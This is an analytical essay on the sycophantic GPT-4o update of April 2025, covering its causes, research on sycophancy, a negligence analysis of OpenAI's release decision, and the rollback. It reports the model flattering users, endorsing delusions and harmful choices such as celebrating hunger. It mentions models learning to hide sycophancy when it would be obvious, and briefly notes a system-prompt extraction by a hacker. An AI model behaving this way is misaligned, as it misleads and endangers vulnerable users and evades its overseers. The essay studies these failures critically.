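Users also can't mark down a fault they don't notice. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had 24 students debug machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the first chatbot, yet 71 per cent noticed no difference, and on average they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable. The experiment was small, and its agreeable chatbot did not gush as the April model did, but it shows why a lack of thumbs-down ratings is weak evidence that the advice was good.

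The closest published experiment to the April update is also from Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer from Meta's chatbot. Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then made three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight of the heart signal (0, 0.1 or 0.3) and compared them in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

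The version with weight 0.1 received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the one without the signal, and the version with weight 0.3 received 28 per cent more. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Helpfulness scores fell by 4 and 16 per cent respectively, and safety scores fell too. The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the most heavily trained version also began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn.

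Han and colleagues showed with real users that, as in the invented example, a modest weight on users' approval can change a model's personality, and the version people reward most can be the least helpful. However, they did not measure sycophancy, and a heart may express more warmth than a thumbs-up. Their paper appeared in May 2025, too late for OpenAI to use it as a warning.

Machine-generated signals can also encourage sycophancy. In another part of *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the researchers asked a language model to write marking schemes for 20 admirable-sounding values, picked because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. The scheme for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", though the instructions had not mentioned agreement. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each scheme and on a scheme favouring the opposite value. After 1,000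 training steps, models trained on the original schemes agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposite schemes. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps and grew throughout. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. The three-point effect is modest, and these results are a reason not to assume that every friendly-sounding signal leads to anything like the April model.

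Training a model's tone may make it more sycophantic even when nobody rewards agreement. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes instructions for rewriting answers to sound like a trusted friend while preserving every fact, and reports that models trained for warmth became more sycophantic. OpenAI wanted the April update to make ChatGPT's default personality "more intuitive and effective", so work on its style could have caused part of the shift, though OpenAI did not list that among the causes.

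### The uncertain role of memory

ChatGPT's memory feature, which lets the model use information from earlier conversations, could have contributed to the flattery. Training might have taught the model to rely more on remembered details about a user, or those details might have brought out an existing tendency to flatter. OpenAI did not say which happened, only that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases and that the company had no evidence of a broad increase.

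Later studies found similar unevenness. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues recorded two weeks of chatbot use by 38 American students, then asked several models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without a profile drawn from each student's conversations. The profile increased overly agreeable advice by 45 per cent in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 16 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable when given the conversations themselves, but not when given the profile.

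The Meta researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, with invented users. Putting a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points in one Claude model and 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else had little effect, so the models seem to have responded to the user's identity rather than to the extra text.

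The way a system stores memories may matter too. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that reread the old conversation, and that extracting memories substantially increased sycophancy. However, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that when people described their conflicts, personalized answers contained more emotional validation and hedging but were no more accepting of the user's version of events.

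None of these studies tested the April model, but they make OpenAI's cautious statement about memory believable. They also show that a test on an account with no history could underestimate the sycophancy a long-standing user would see.

### How far the cause is established

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and hedged nearly every step, writing that the changes "may have" played a part and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Users got more balanced answers after the rollback to an earlier version, which suggests that something in the update caused the flattery. But the rollback can't separate the effects of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from those of memory, fresher data or changes OpenAI didn't name.

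An ablation, in which engineers rerun the training with one change removed and compare the results, could have separated the effects of the three changes. A full comparison would require eight models, one for each combination of changes present or absent. OpenAI had already tested its adjustments one at a time, and if it had kept those models, it could have scored each for sycophancy after the rollback. It published no such comparison, and no weights or sycophancy scores for the versions before and after the update.

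OpenAI's two explanations also seem somewhat inconsistent. On 29 April it described thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of training its models and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later it said that the update had "introduced" a signal based on those ratings. Simon Willison (2025), a developer who closely follows the behaviour of AI models, wrote on his blog that he was surprised this seemed to be the first such use of data OpenAI had collected for a couple of years. OpenAI may have used the ratings in another way before, such as to select training examples, but it did not say.

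The thumbs signal is the most plausible main cause. Theory, Meta's live experiment and the earlier simulations by Williams and colleagues all support this. There is much less support for the claim that the changes were harmless separately and harmful together. OpenAI's evidence that they were harmless separately is that each "had looked beneficial individually", but the tests it used also missed the problem in the finished model. So one of the changes might have produced most of the flattery by itself.

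This uncertainty affects which precaution OpenAI should have taken. If the thumbs signal was enough on its own to cause the flattery, the published warnings applied directly, and giving the signal less weight or leaving it out would have been an obvious safeguard. If the flattery came from an interaction, that safeguard was harder to identify in advance, and testing the finished model was the better one.

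### Hard to predict, easy to test

Interactions between training changes are difficult to predict. Ten adjustments can combine in 1,023 ways, and nobody can study them all. The direction of the effect also depends on details of the rewards that are hard to see in the raw ratings. An engineer who did not predict that these particular changes would lead the model to flatter users made no obvious mistake.

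But only one combination of changes goes to users, and OpenAI already evaluated the combined model before launch. It could have tested that model for sycophancy without knowing how the changes interact. Steven Adler, who had led testing for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". He also wondered what such tests would have shown.

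The number of prompts needed to detect a shift depends on its size. The Meta researchers used 3,328 prompts per model to study differences of about three percentage points. A jump from 5 to 65 per cent, as in the invented example, would show up with twenty. OpenAI never published the size of the real shift, but users noticed it without any test, which suggests that it was closer to the large jump. Tone was also measurable. Han and colleagues used an openly available sentiment classifier to detect their models' growing cheerfulness.

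The new signal also made one of OpenAI's existing checks less informative. Its A/B tests relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the April update had trained the model to earn. The model was therefore likely to score well on that measure whether it had become more useful or only more flattering. In Meta's A/B test, the version with the most hearts also had the lowest helpfulness score. OpenAI could have recognized the problem before the launch, since it knew it was training the model on the same kind of ratings it used in its tests.

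## The decision to release on 24 and 25 April 2025

OpenAI checked the finished model in four ways before releasing it to everyone: offline evaluations, safety evaluations, hands-on testing by its own experts, and an A/B test. The experts had doubts, but the other checks appear to have favoured the update, and OpenAI released it. Whether that was careless depends largely on how much weight the favourable results deserved and what the experts had reported.

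### The four checks

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and tried those on some users. The version that did best, which staff came to call HH, became the April update.

The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI uses these scores to estimate how useful people will find a model, and it reported that the results, including those on behaviour, "generally looked good". But no release test specifically tracked sycophancy, so good scores were little evidence of whether the model was sycophantic. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, a related problem, but had not made their work part of the release process.

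The safety evaluations could block a launch. They dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help to hurt others, but also covered high-stakes questions about subjects like suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (inventing facts), but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release. OpenAI did not publish the April update's safety results, but the update presumably passed, since OpenAI runs its safety checks before an A/B test.

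The model could pass those tests and still behave as it later did, because the people most at risk from a flattering model mean no harm to anyone. Someone who asks about the dangers of stopping a medicine needs the same facts as someone who says they have stopped, but only the second person's message invites congratulations. A test made up of questions could therefore easily miss the problem.

In hands-on testing, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk to a new model and judge whether its answers feel helpful and respectful. Some were concerned about the April model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

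In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that concerns about a model's general behaviour and personality were not "launch-blocking" at the time. The testers therefore could not block the release, and OpenAI had no set rule for weighing a vague concern against a favourable metric.

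### What an A/B test can miss

OpenAI has not published the size of its trial, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the update leads one user in 100,000 into serious harm, for instance by encouraging them to stop taking a drug they need. A trial with 100,000 users would then produce one case on average, but would have about a 37 per cent chance (e⁻¹) of producing none. At the same rate, releasing the update to all 500 million weekly users would lead to about 5,000 cases.

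A trial with no cases would not be very reassuring. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if there are no cases among n users, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. For a trial of 100,000 users, that is 3 in 100,000, or 15,000 cases among all users.

Some users of the old version also come to harm, so the company has to detect a difference between two small rates. If the update doubled the rate of harm from one to two in 100,000, the trial would need about 2.4 million users in each group for an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

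Even that assumes someone is counting cases of harm. OpenAI was counting ratings, preferences and visits, and a user harmed by flattery might raise all three. Time also matters, because dependence and delusion can take weeks to develop.

A larger or longer A/B test would therefore have been an inefficient way to look for rare injuries. It wasn't needed to find the flattery, which was so common that anyone who read a few dozen of the trial conversations would probably have noticed it. The flattery may even have shown up in the A/B test as a rise in preferences and daily returns. To tell whether the model was more useful or only more flattering, OpenAI needed a different kind of evidence, such as what its testers had just provided.

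### Two accounts of the testers' warnings

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave a different account in November. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had said that the model, HH, felt off. They describe it as too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss the sycophancy.

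OpenAI's explanation and the employees' account agree that testers noticed something wrong, that the numbers looked good, and that OpenAI gave the numbers more weight. Franzen (2025) drew that conclusion in *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o*, published the same day as OpenAI's explanation and six months before the employees' account. The two accounts differ on whether anyone had called the problem sycophancy before the launch, and whether the people who approved the launch knew that.

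Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI denied only that testers flagged sycophancy "as part of our internal hands-on testing", and in the same sentence it acknowledged that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The Slack channel may have hosted one of those discussions, outside the formal test. Or the testers may have written "too effusive" in their reports and used the word "sycophancy" only among themselves.

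When the team opened the Slack channel is also uncertain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no date, but they mention the channel after the A/B test and before the sentence "But when decision time came, performance metrics won out over vibes," which implies that it existed before the release. If the team opened it on 26 April, when users were already complaining, there is no conflict.

Neither account is neutral. OpenAI wrote its explanation within a week, when memories were fresh, but it had an interest in describing the warnings as vague. The employees spoke months later, after deaths and lawsuits, and may have remembered their unease as clearer than it was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former staff, so they probably got the general picture right, though the report that the team found HH "off" comes from one member. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, answered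 questions on Reddit soon after the rollback and described the flattery as a tuning mistake. "We didn't bake in enough nuance," she said. VentureBeat's (2025) report of the session mentions no warning from her team, but she was answering the public on her employer's behalf and had good reason not to bring one up.

Later retellings make stronger claims than the original reporting. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes the New York Times investigation, says the team warned against the release and management approved it to prioritize engagement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries support neither claim in those terms. Saying that a model feels off is not the same as advising against its release, and the "performance metrics" included users' preferences as well as their daily returns.

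Records could settle most of this, especially the date and first messages of the Slack channel, the testers' written notes, and whatever information the person who approved the launch had at the time. Investigators may obtain some of these. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for records on sycophancy and user retention. According to the legal commentary *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, the states' theory is that OpenAI released the model without adequate testing and knowing that the pursuit of approval conflicted with accuracy. The claim about testing doesn't depend on the Slack channel, but the claim about knowledge would be much stronger if the channel existed before the launch.

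The answer affects how serious the fault was. If OpenAI had vague complaints about tone and no test for sycophancy, the most likely charge is negligence, since it failed to look into a risk it should have recognized. If its own specialists had named the problem and executives released the model anyway, the charge is closer to recklessness.

A complaint about "over-the-top language" would still be some way short of evidence of recklessness. It concerns the model's manners, and someone reading it could expect nothing worse than annoyed users. A message in which someone warned that the model might encourage a person in a mental health crisis would be very different evidence, but no published account contains one from before the release. Adler concluded in May 2025 that OpenAI "didn't know" the model was disobeying its goals because the company hadn't run the right tests. On that view, OpenAI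 was at fault for allowing itself to remain unaware of the problem.

### Pricing the missing test

Hand's formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent, can show how likely harm had to be before a sycophancy test was worth its cost. For N users, each with a probability p of suffering a loss of size L because of the update, a test that would prevent all of the loss is worth a burden B when

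B < N × p × L.

Suppose that N is 500 million, the average loss is $10,000 and the test costs $1 million. These figures are invented too. The two sides are equal when

p = 1,000,000 ÷ (500,000,000 × 10,000) = 1 in 5 million.

That is 100 cases among all of ChatGPT's users. If OpenAI should have expected more than 100, it should have paid for the test.

Someone who acts on bad financial advice could plausibly lose $10,000. VentureBeat describes a widely shared post in which a Reddit user presented a joke business selling excrement on a stick, and ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. Other people ask such questions in earnest. Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make "meaningful life decisions" based on advice that was only meant to make them feel good.

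The test alone might well have cost less than $1 million, since Anthropic's question set was already public and a few staff could write several hundred more prompts within weeks. The larger burden might come if the model failed and OpenAI had to postpone the release and retrain it. A test may also miss some of the harm, and OpenAI might prevent much of the harm without a test by withdrawing a bad update. The table shows how the break-even point changes with these assumptions. The last column gives the number of cases that would occur if the update reached everyone and was never withdrawn.

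| Assumptions | Break-even rate | Cases among 500 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Loss $10,000, burden $1 million | 1 in 5 million | 100 |
| The same, but the test prevents only half the harm | 1 in 2.5 million | 200 |
| The test prevents half, and withdrawal would avoid 90 per cent of the harm anyway | 1 in 250,000 | 2,000 |
| The same, with a burden of $100 million | 1 in 2,500 | 200,000 |
| Loss $10 million (a death), burden $100 million, the test prevents all the harm | 1 in 50 million | 10 |

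The break-even rate in the fourth row is 2,000 times the rate in the first, so a lawyer for either side could choose assumptions that win the case. But the choice isn't arbitrary, because the rows describe different precautions. A burden of $1 million is a generous estimate of the cost of running a test, while $100 million might be the cost of holding back an important product for a long time. OpenAI can more easily justify refusing to cancel the launch over a vague complaint than failing to take a few days to find out what the complaint meant.

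OpenAI said that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected a "fairly subtle" change. That expectation helps explain why nobody was alarmed, but it also lowers the burden of delay, because users would have lost little by waiting another week for a subtle change.

The calculation assumes that every user faces the same risk, whereas a flattering model endangers some people far more than others. It adds up money, illness and death as if they were interchangeable, and a court might exclude purely financial losses. It ignores the benefits of a better model that users would have missed during a delay. On the other hand, it assigns the whole cost of the test to one release, although OpenAI could have reused the test on every later model. Above all, nobody in April 2025 knew p to within even a factor of ten, but when the break-even rate is one in several million, a developer doesn't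 need a precise estimate to see that a test is worth running.

### The case for negligence

OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but did not check whether the model followed it. A firm that writes a rule against a failure has shown that it can foresee that failure, so it can't easily argue afterwards that it could not have thought to test for it. Anthropic had published such a test in 2022, and OpenAI had begun developing its own.

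The way OpenAI treated the testers' doubts is harder to defend than the missing test. OpenAI describes the vibe check as a way to catch problems "that automated evals or A/B tests might miss". The testers reported a possible problem, and OpenAI set their report aside because the automated evaluations and the A/B test looked good. If good results on those tests are enough to overrule the vibe check, it cannot serve that purpose. Willison called the decision to set the report aside "the biggest miss" in the affair.

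OpenAI framed the decision as whether to withhold the update based only on subjective impressions. This also left out the obvious option of asking the testers for the conversations that bothered them, putting similar prompts to the old and new versions, and comparing the answers. An afternoon of this might have turned the impression that the model was "slightly off" into a specific finding. OpenAI has not said whether anyone tried this comparison.

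OpenAI could also have taken longer than two days over the release. Pausing for a week at 1 per cent of users would have caused only a short delay and exposed about 5 million people, enough for public complaints to appear before the other 495 million got the update.

Critics also point to OpenAI's priorities. Georgetown Law notes that the company substantially reduced its safety workforce in the year before the update and dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024. This is weaker evidence than commercial pressure, since that team worked on controlling future systems far more capable than people, and its members might never have tested ChatGPT's tone. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes GPT-4o as an internal "growth engine" credited with big jumps in daily users. Wanting growth isn't negligent, but a company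 that wants people to return has reason to be suspicious when the version they return to most is also the one its own experts find too eager to please.

### The case for a reasonable error

OpenAI's defenders can point out that the company tested the model in several ways, with mostly good results. The people who tried the update preferred it. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That inference is usually sensible, since people stop using tools that don't help them. A company that put its staff's taste ahead of its users' preferences would often make its product worse.

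Jang said on Reddit that some users had liked the April model's outgoing, emoji-filled style and found it inspiring for brainstorming and design, while others found it cringeworthy. Testers who complained about tone might have belonged to the second group. Their jobs also made them sensitive to changes that ordinary users wouldn't mind.

If OpenAI's testers rarely objected to a model, this complaint should have stood out. But if someone on the team finds something off about nearly every candidate, a complaint carries little information, and a firm that stopped for each one would rarely release anything. OpenAI has released no figures on how often its testers object, so an outsider can't say how unusual the warning was.

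There was also no settled practice for OpenAI to violate. Anthropic had a research test for sycophancy, but that doesn't show that Anthropic or anyone else would have stopped a release over a bad score. Developers were still working out how to test for such tendencies that summer. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which the two companies agreed in early summer to run their in-house tests, including tests for sycophancy, on each other's public models.

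Industry custom is relevant to negligence in law but doesn't decide it. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, Learned Hand's court found tug owners at fault for lacking working radios that would have picked up storm warnings, although carrying radios was not yet customary. An industry can be slow to adopt a cheap and available precaution, and a set of test prompts in 2025 is fairly comparable to a radio in 1932. Still, OpenAI's omission is easier to excuse than it would have been if every competitor had required the test.

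Finally, OpenAI could reverse the release. A drug company has to be almost certain a pill is safe before selling it, because it can't recall one that someone has swallowed. A developer who can restore the old model within days may reasonably accept more uncertainty and learn from actual use. OpenAI had changed GPT-4o's personality several times before and had no obvious reason to expect to have to undo this change quickly.

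The ability to roll back an update is a good reason to launch with less testing only if the company will notice when something goes wrong. OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so in practice it relied on users to complain. They did, because the flattery was absurd. VentureBeat reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, said GPT-4o had attracted attention for being "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A model that flattered users more subtly might have stayed in service for months. A rollback also can't restore the savings or health of someone who has already acted on the model's advice.

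OpenAI was not careless merely because it gave weight to what users liked, and it probably was not obliged to cancel the release when a few testers felt uneasy. But none of the arguments in its defence explains why it did not follow up that unease with a quick and easy test for a fault it had already forbidden in writing. On the public evidence, that was more likely than not a failure of reasonable care, even if OpenAI's account of the warnings is accurate.

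Hindsight could be distorting that judgment. If the April model had turned out to be merely chatty, nobody would have accused OpenAI of negligence, and the testers' doubts would have gone unreported. But the company's conduct would have been the same, and a reviewer of the launch file could still have asked why a report of odd behaviour led to no further test. The criticism therefore doesn't rely on anything that happened after 25 April, although later events do make it seem more serious. Had the model been harmless, the reviewer would probably have called the missing test a lapse and moved on.

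### Whether a firm knows what one team knows

Several groups within OpenAI each held part of the relevant knowledge, although the argument so far has treated the company as a single agent. The engineers who designed the training knew that they had added a reward for thumbs-up ratings. Model Behavior had noticed that the result was off. Altman and his lieutenants had seen the strange emails in March, and the researchers working with MIT had linked very heavy use with dependence. Nobody may have put all this together. Someone who did would have seen that a model trained to win approval, which the company's specialists found odd, was about to reach a public that included people who already believed ChatGPT was revealing cosmic secrets to them.

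American law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn about matters within their jobs. Otherwise a firm could protect itself by keeping bad news from anyone with authority. The rule fits negligence well. If the Model Behavior team had named sycophancy on Slack and the message never reached whoever approved the launch, OpenAI would have a poor excuse, since finding such problems was that team's job.

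OpenAI wrote that it weighed the testers' concerns, which it called "subjective flags", against the positive results, so whoever made the decision knew that the concerns existed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but they do not say who gave the final approval or how much detail that person had.

Adding up different people's knowledge is much less convincing as a basis for finding recklessness, because a person can consciously disregard a risk only if they are aware of it. If one employee knows that the model flatters, another knows that some users are fragile, and neither has spoken to the other, no one has consciously disregarded the danger that flattery poses to fragile users. The company may be badly organized, which can be a serious fault, but that is different from knowingly taking the risk. A finding of recklessness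 would require that at least one person with influence over the launch understood the danger and let the release proceed.

### Blame without awareness

Some philosophers would say that OpenAI's staff don't deserve moral blame even if they were negligent. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have each argued that people are rarely to blame for what they do in ignorance. On this view, someone who does wrong without realizing it is blameworthy only if they are to blame for their ignorance, which requires that it came from some earlier wrong, such as a failure to check. If they didn't realize that failing to check was wrong either, the same test applies to that failure. They are therefore to blame only if their ignorance traces back to something they did while knowing it was wrong.

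OpenAI's decision-makers knew about the testers' doubts, considered them and chose to release the update anyway. This may not be such a point, because they could have known about the doubts without believing that they ought to act on them. By OpenAI's account, they thought that the users' positive response was the better guide. If so, they made a mistake about how to weigh evidence, and Rosen and Zimmerman would look for an earlier fault behind that mistake.

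The sceptics' condition would be met if the person who approved the release of HH believed at the time that it was wrong and went ahead for the sake of growth or convenience. Even the New York Times account does not clearly show this. Members of the Model Behavior team may have thought the release was wrong, but they didn't approve it. An earlier decision could also meet the condition, for example if a manager postponed the sycophancy tests while believing that OpenAI had a duty to run them first. There is no public evidence of either.

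Many philosophers reject the sceptics' condition because it excuses too many people. People who do wrong seldom fully believe that they are doing so, so the condition would excuse most careless drivers and inattentive doctors as well as OpenAI's managers. Rosen accepts much of this consequence and concludes that confident judgments of blame are rarely justified. His critics reply that people can be at fault for not using abilities that they had and could fairly be expected to use. This reply is especially plausible for someone whose job is to decide what a warning means, because that person has accepted the task of noticing problems, has colleagues to consult, and can take another day to decide.

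If the critics are right, whoever approved the April update may deserve some blame for not asking the testers one more question, though less than someone who saw the danger and ignored it. If the sceptics are right, the approver may deserve none. The law of negligence does not depend on whether the approver deserves blame. A person who is free of blame can still owe something to the people hurt by their mistake.

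## The rollback and OpenAI's two public explanations

OpenAI removed the April update within five days of starting to release it, and three days later it had published two explanations of what went wrong. Several commentators praised how it handled the problem. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and OpenAI didn't tell users this in either explanation.

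### From release to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday 25 April. That Friday's entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* listed changes to memory, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. It did not mention the new reward signal.

Altman acknowledged the flattery almost immediately. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), first published on 26 April, reports that he had already admitted that the model "glazes too much", meaning it overpraises people, and promised a fix. OpenAI spent the two days after the rollout monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback.

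Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) dates Altman's better-known admission to Sunday 27 April. In the full post, which Fortune reproduced, he blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the annoying personality, said parts of it were very good, and promised some fixes that day and others that week.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions. On Monday the teams that work on ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room in San Francisco, and the company began a full rollback. OpenAI said the rollback took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Free users got the older model overnight, and paying users were due to follow on Tuesday 29 April. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports that everyone had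 the older model by late Tuesday.

By then users had posted many examples on social media. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, collects several. One user described sacrificing three cows and two cats to save a toaster from a runaway trolley, and ChatGPT approved of the user's priorities. Another complained about the flattery, and ChatGPT replied that noticing it showed unusual self-awareness. A third pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. Georgetown Law cites another user, who reported that after an hour of conversation ChatGPT began insisting that they were a messenger from God.

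Many of these people were joking or testing the model. Their posts are good evidence of how it could behave, but they can't show how often it behaved that way or whether it hurt anyone.

OpenAI detected the flattery in large part through public complaints. It listed user feedback among the things it monitored, and it has not identified any internal measurement that exposed the problem. Such measurements can lead to a rollback. According to its release notes, OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, in June 2025 after less than a week because automated tools had detected a rise in content flags. But these tools detect only the faults that engineers build them to look for.

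Relying on complaints also misses users who believed the flattery, because they had no reason to complain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update. These were people who recognized the flattery as absurd. The users at greatest risk therefore depended on less vulnerable users to report the problem.

Spending two days monitoring the update was defensible if staff thought the problem was only an irritating tone. It is harder to defend if they had already seen the posts about medication and delusions, because OpenAI could change ChatGPT's instructions overnight. The public record doesn't show when anyone who could act on those posts first saw them.

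### The change to the system prompt

A system prompt is text that a developer puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Users don't normally see it, and the developer can rewrite it without retraining the model, so OpenAI could use it as a first remedy.

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator obtained the system prompts from before and after the change by tricking ChatGPT into revealing them. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows the differences. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one told it to engage "warmly yet honestly", to be direct, and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

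Willison added a correction to his post after OpenAI confirmed that the system prompt's old line about matching the user's vibe had not caused the flattery. Other observers said the line had been in the prompt for much longer. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had earlier encouraged the view that the old wording was the cause when he wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found an "antidote".

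The correction matters because a badly worded instruction would have been a small mistake that was easy to fix completely. If the cause lay in training, new instructions could only partly suppress the tendency. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, pointed out that training stores such behaviour in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so a developer can't just switch it off. Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said on Reddit that system prompts are too blunt to reliably produce behaviour as delicate as graceful disagreement.

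Adler told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that telling a model not to be sycophantic may only teach it to avoid sycophancy "when it'll be obvious". That would hide the problem from a company that relied on complaints. OpenAI was therefore right to treat the new prompt as a stopgap and replace the model.

### Which version came back

OpenAI did not identify the restored model by name or date in either explanation, calling it "an earlier version" in one and "the previous GPT‑4o version" in the other. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed OpenAI employees, report that it was the late March version, known inside the company as GG. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as a model from 20 November 2024 but gives no source.

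OpenAI's release notes suggest that the rollback restored the March version of GPT-4o rather than the November one. On 29 April, OpenAI wrote in them that it had "reverted the most recent update to GPT-4o". The GPT-4o update listed before the April one is dated 27 March 2025. Returning to the November model would also have meant undoing the March update and one from 29 January, which had extended the model's training data by seven months.

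The November date may come from a difference in naming. OpenAI sells developers access to dated copies of its models, and it said in March that a dated copy with the latest improvements would follow "in the coming weeks". A writer looking up the formal name of the previous version could have found the November copy and assumed ChatGPT was using it. Either way, the March version is much more likely to be correct.

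That version had the same fault, probably to a lesser degree. Altman had complained about the last *couple* of updates, which suggests he meant March as well as April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries state that GG was one of the versions he meant. The surge of complaints came after the April release, so eWeek probably went too far in suggesting that the whole problem stemmed from the March update.

The problem may predate GG. Altman and his colleagues received the puzzling emails about ChatGPT's cosmic revelations in March. Unless all of them arrived in the last few days of the month, some of the senders had been using an earlier version. OpenAI may therefore have had no recent version without the problem.

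Early checks of the restored model had mixed results. When a reporter for CNN (2025) asked it whether she was a god, it replied that there was no evidence that any human was literally a deity. That is a better answer than the supposed divine messenger received, but it is only one answer to a blunt question. On 8 May, Adler described the results of his sycophancy tests on ChatGPT as "extremely weird".

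Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose GG because it did not want to lose the March improvements in mathematics, science and coding. This was a reasonable emergency measure, because GG had already served ChatGPT's users for four weeks, so engineers knew it ran reliably, and the rollback removed whatever extra flattery the April update had added.

The rollback is harder to defend as a lasting solution. A developer may restore a flawed earlier model as a temporary fix, but it should disclose the flaw and develop a replacement. By 27 April Altman had said publicly that more than one update was at fault. From then on, OpenAI knew it was offering hundreds of millions of people a model that was still somewhat sycophantic, so it could not fairly treat the matter as closed when the rollback finished.

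### What OpenAI admitted

OpenAI published its first explanation late on 29 April, as the rollback was ending. It attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and wrote "we fell short". It described the effects as uncomfortable, unsettling and distressing. It also said that "a single default can't capture every preference" and proposed letting people choose among several personalities.

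This made sycophancy sound partly like a matter of taste. A choice of personalities helps people who find gushing praise annoying, but not people who enjoy hearing that they are prophets, because they can choose the most flattering option. Willison called the post "relatively thin", though he found it notable that OpenAI had addressed the matter on its news site at all.

OpenAI published a second, longer explanation on 2 May. It said that the model's sycophancy could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, and suggested that several training changes had combined to cause the problem. OpenAI also admitted that it had no release test for sycophancy, that it should have paid closer attention to its expert testers, and that launching the model was "the wrong call".

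In its 29 April post, OpenAI described a training error, which could happen to a careful company. In its 2 May post, it also described a decision in which people gave too little weight to a warning they had received, and this admission is much more relevant to negligence.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance and that its release notes had said too little about what had changed. Users who found ChatGPT strangely enthusiastic on 26 April could not have learned from the notes that OpenAI had trained it on users' approval.

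OpenAI's staff may have been more certain of the cause than the company was in public. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examined the components of the April update and "discovered the culprit": training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This is closer to OpenAI's simple account of 29 April than to its hedged theory of 2 May. The investigators may have known more than OpenAI published, or employees may have simplified the story when retelling it months later.

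### What OpenAI promised

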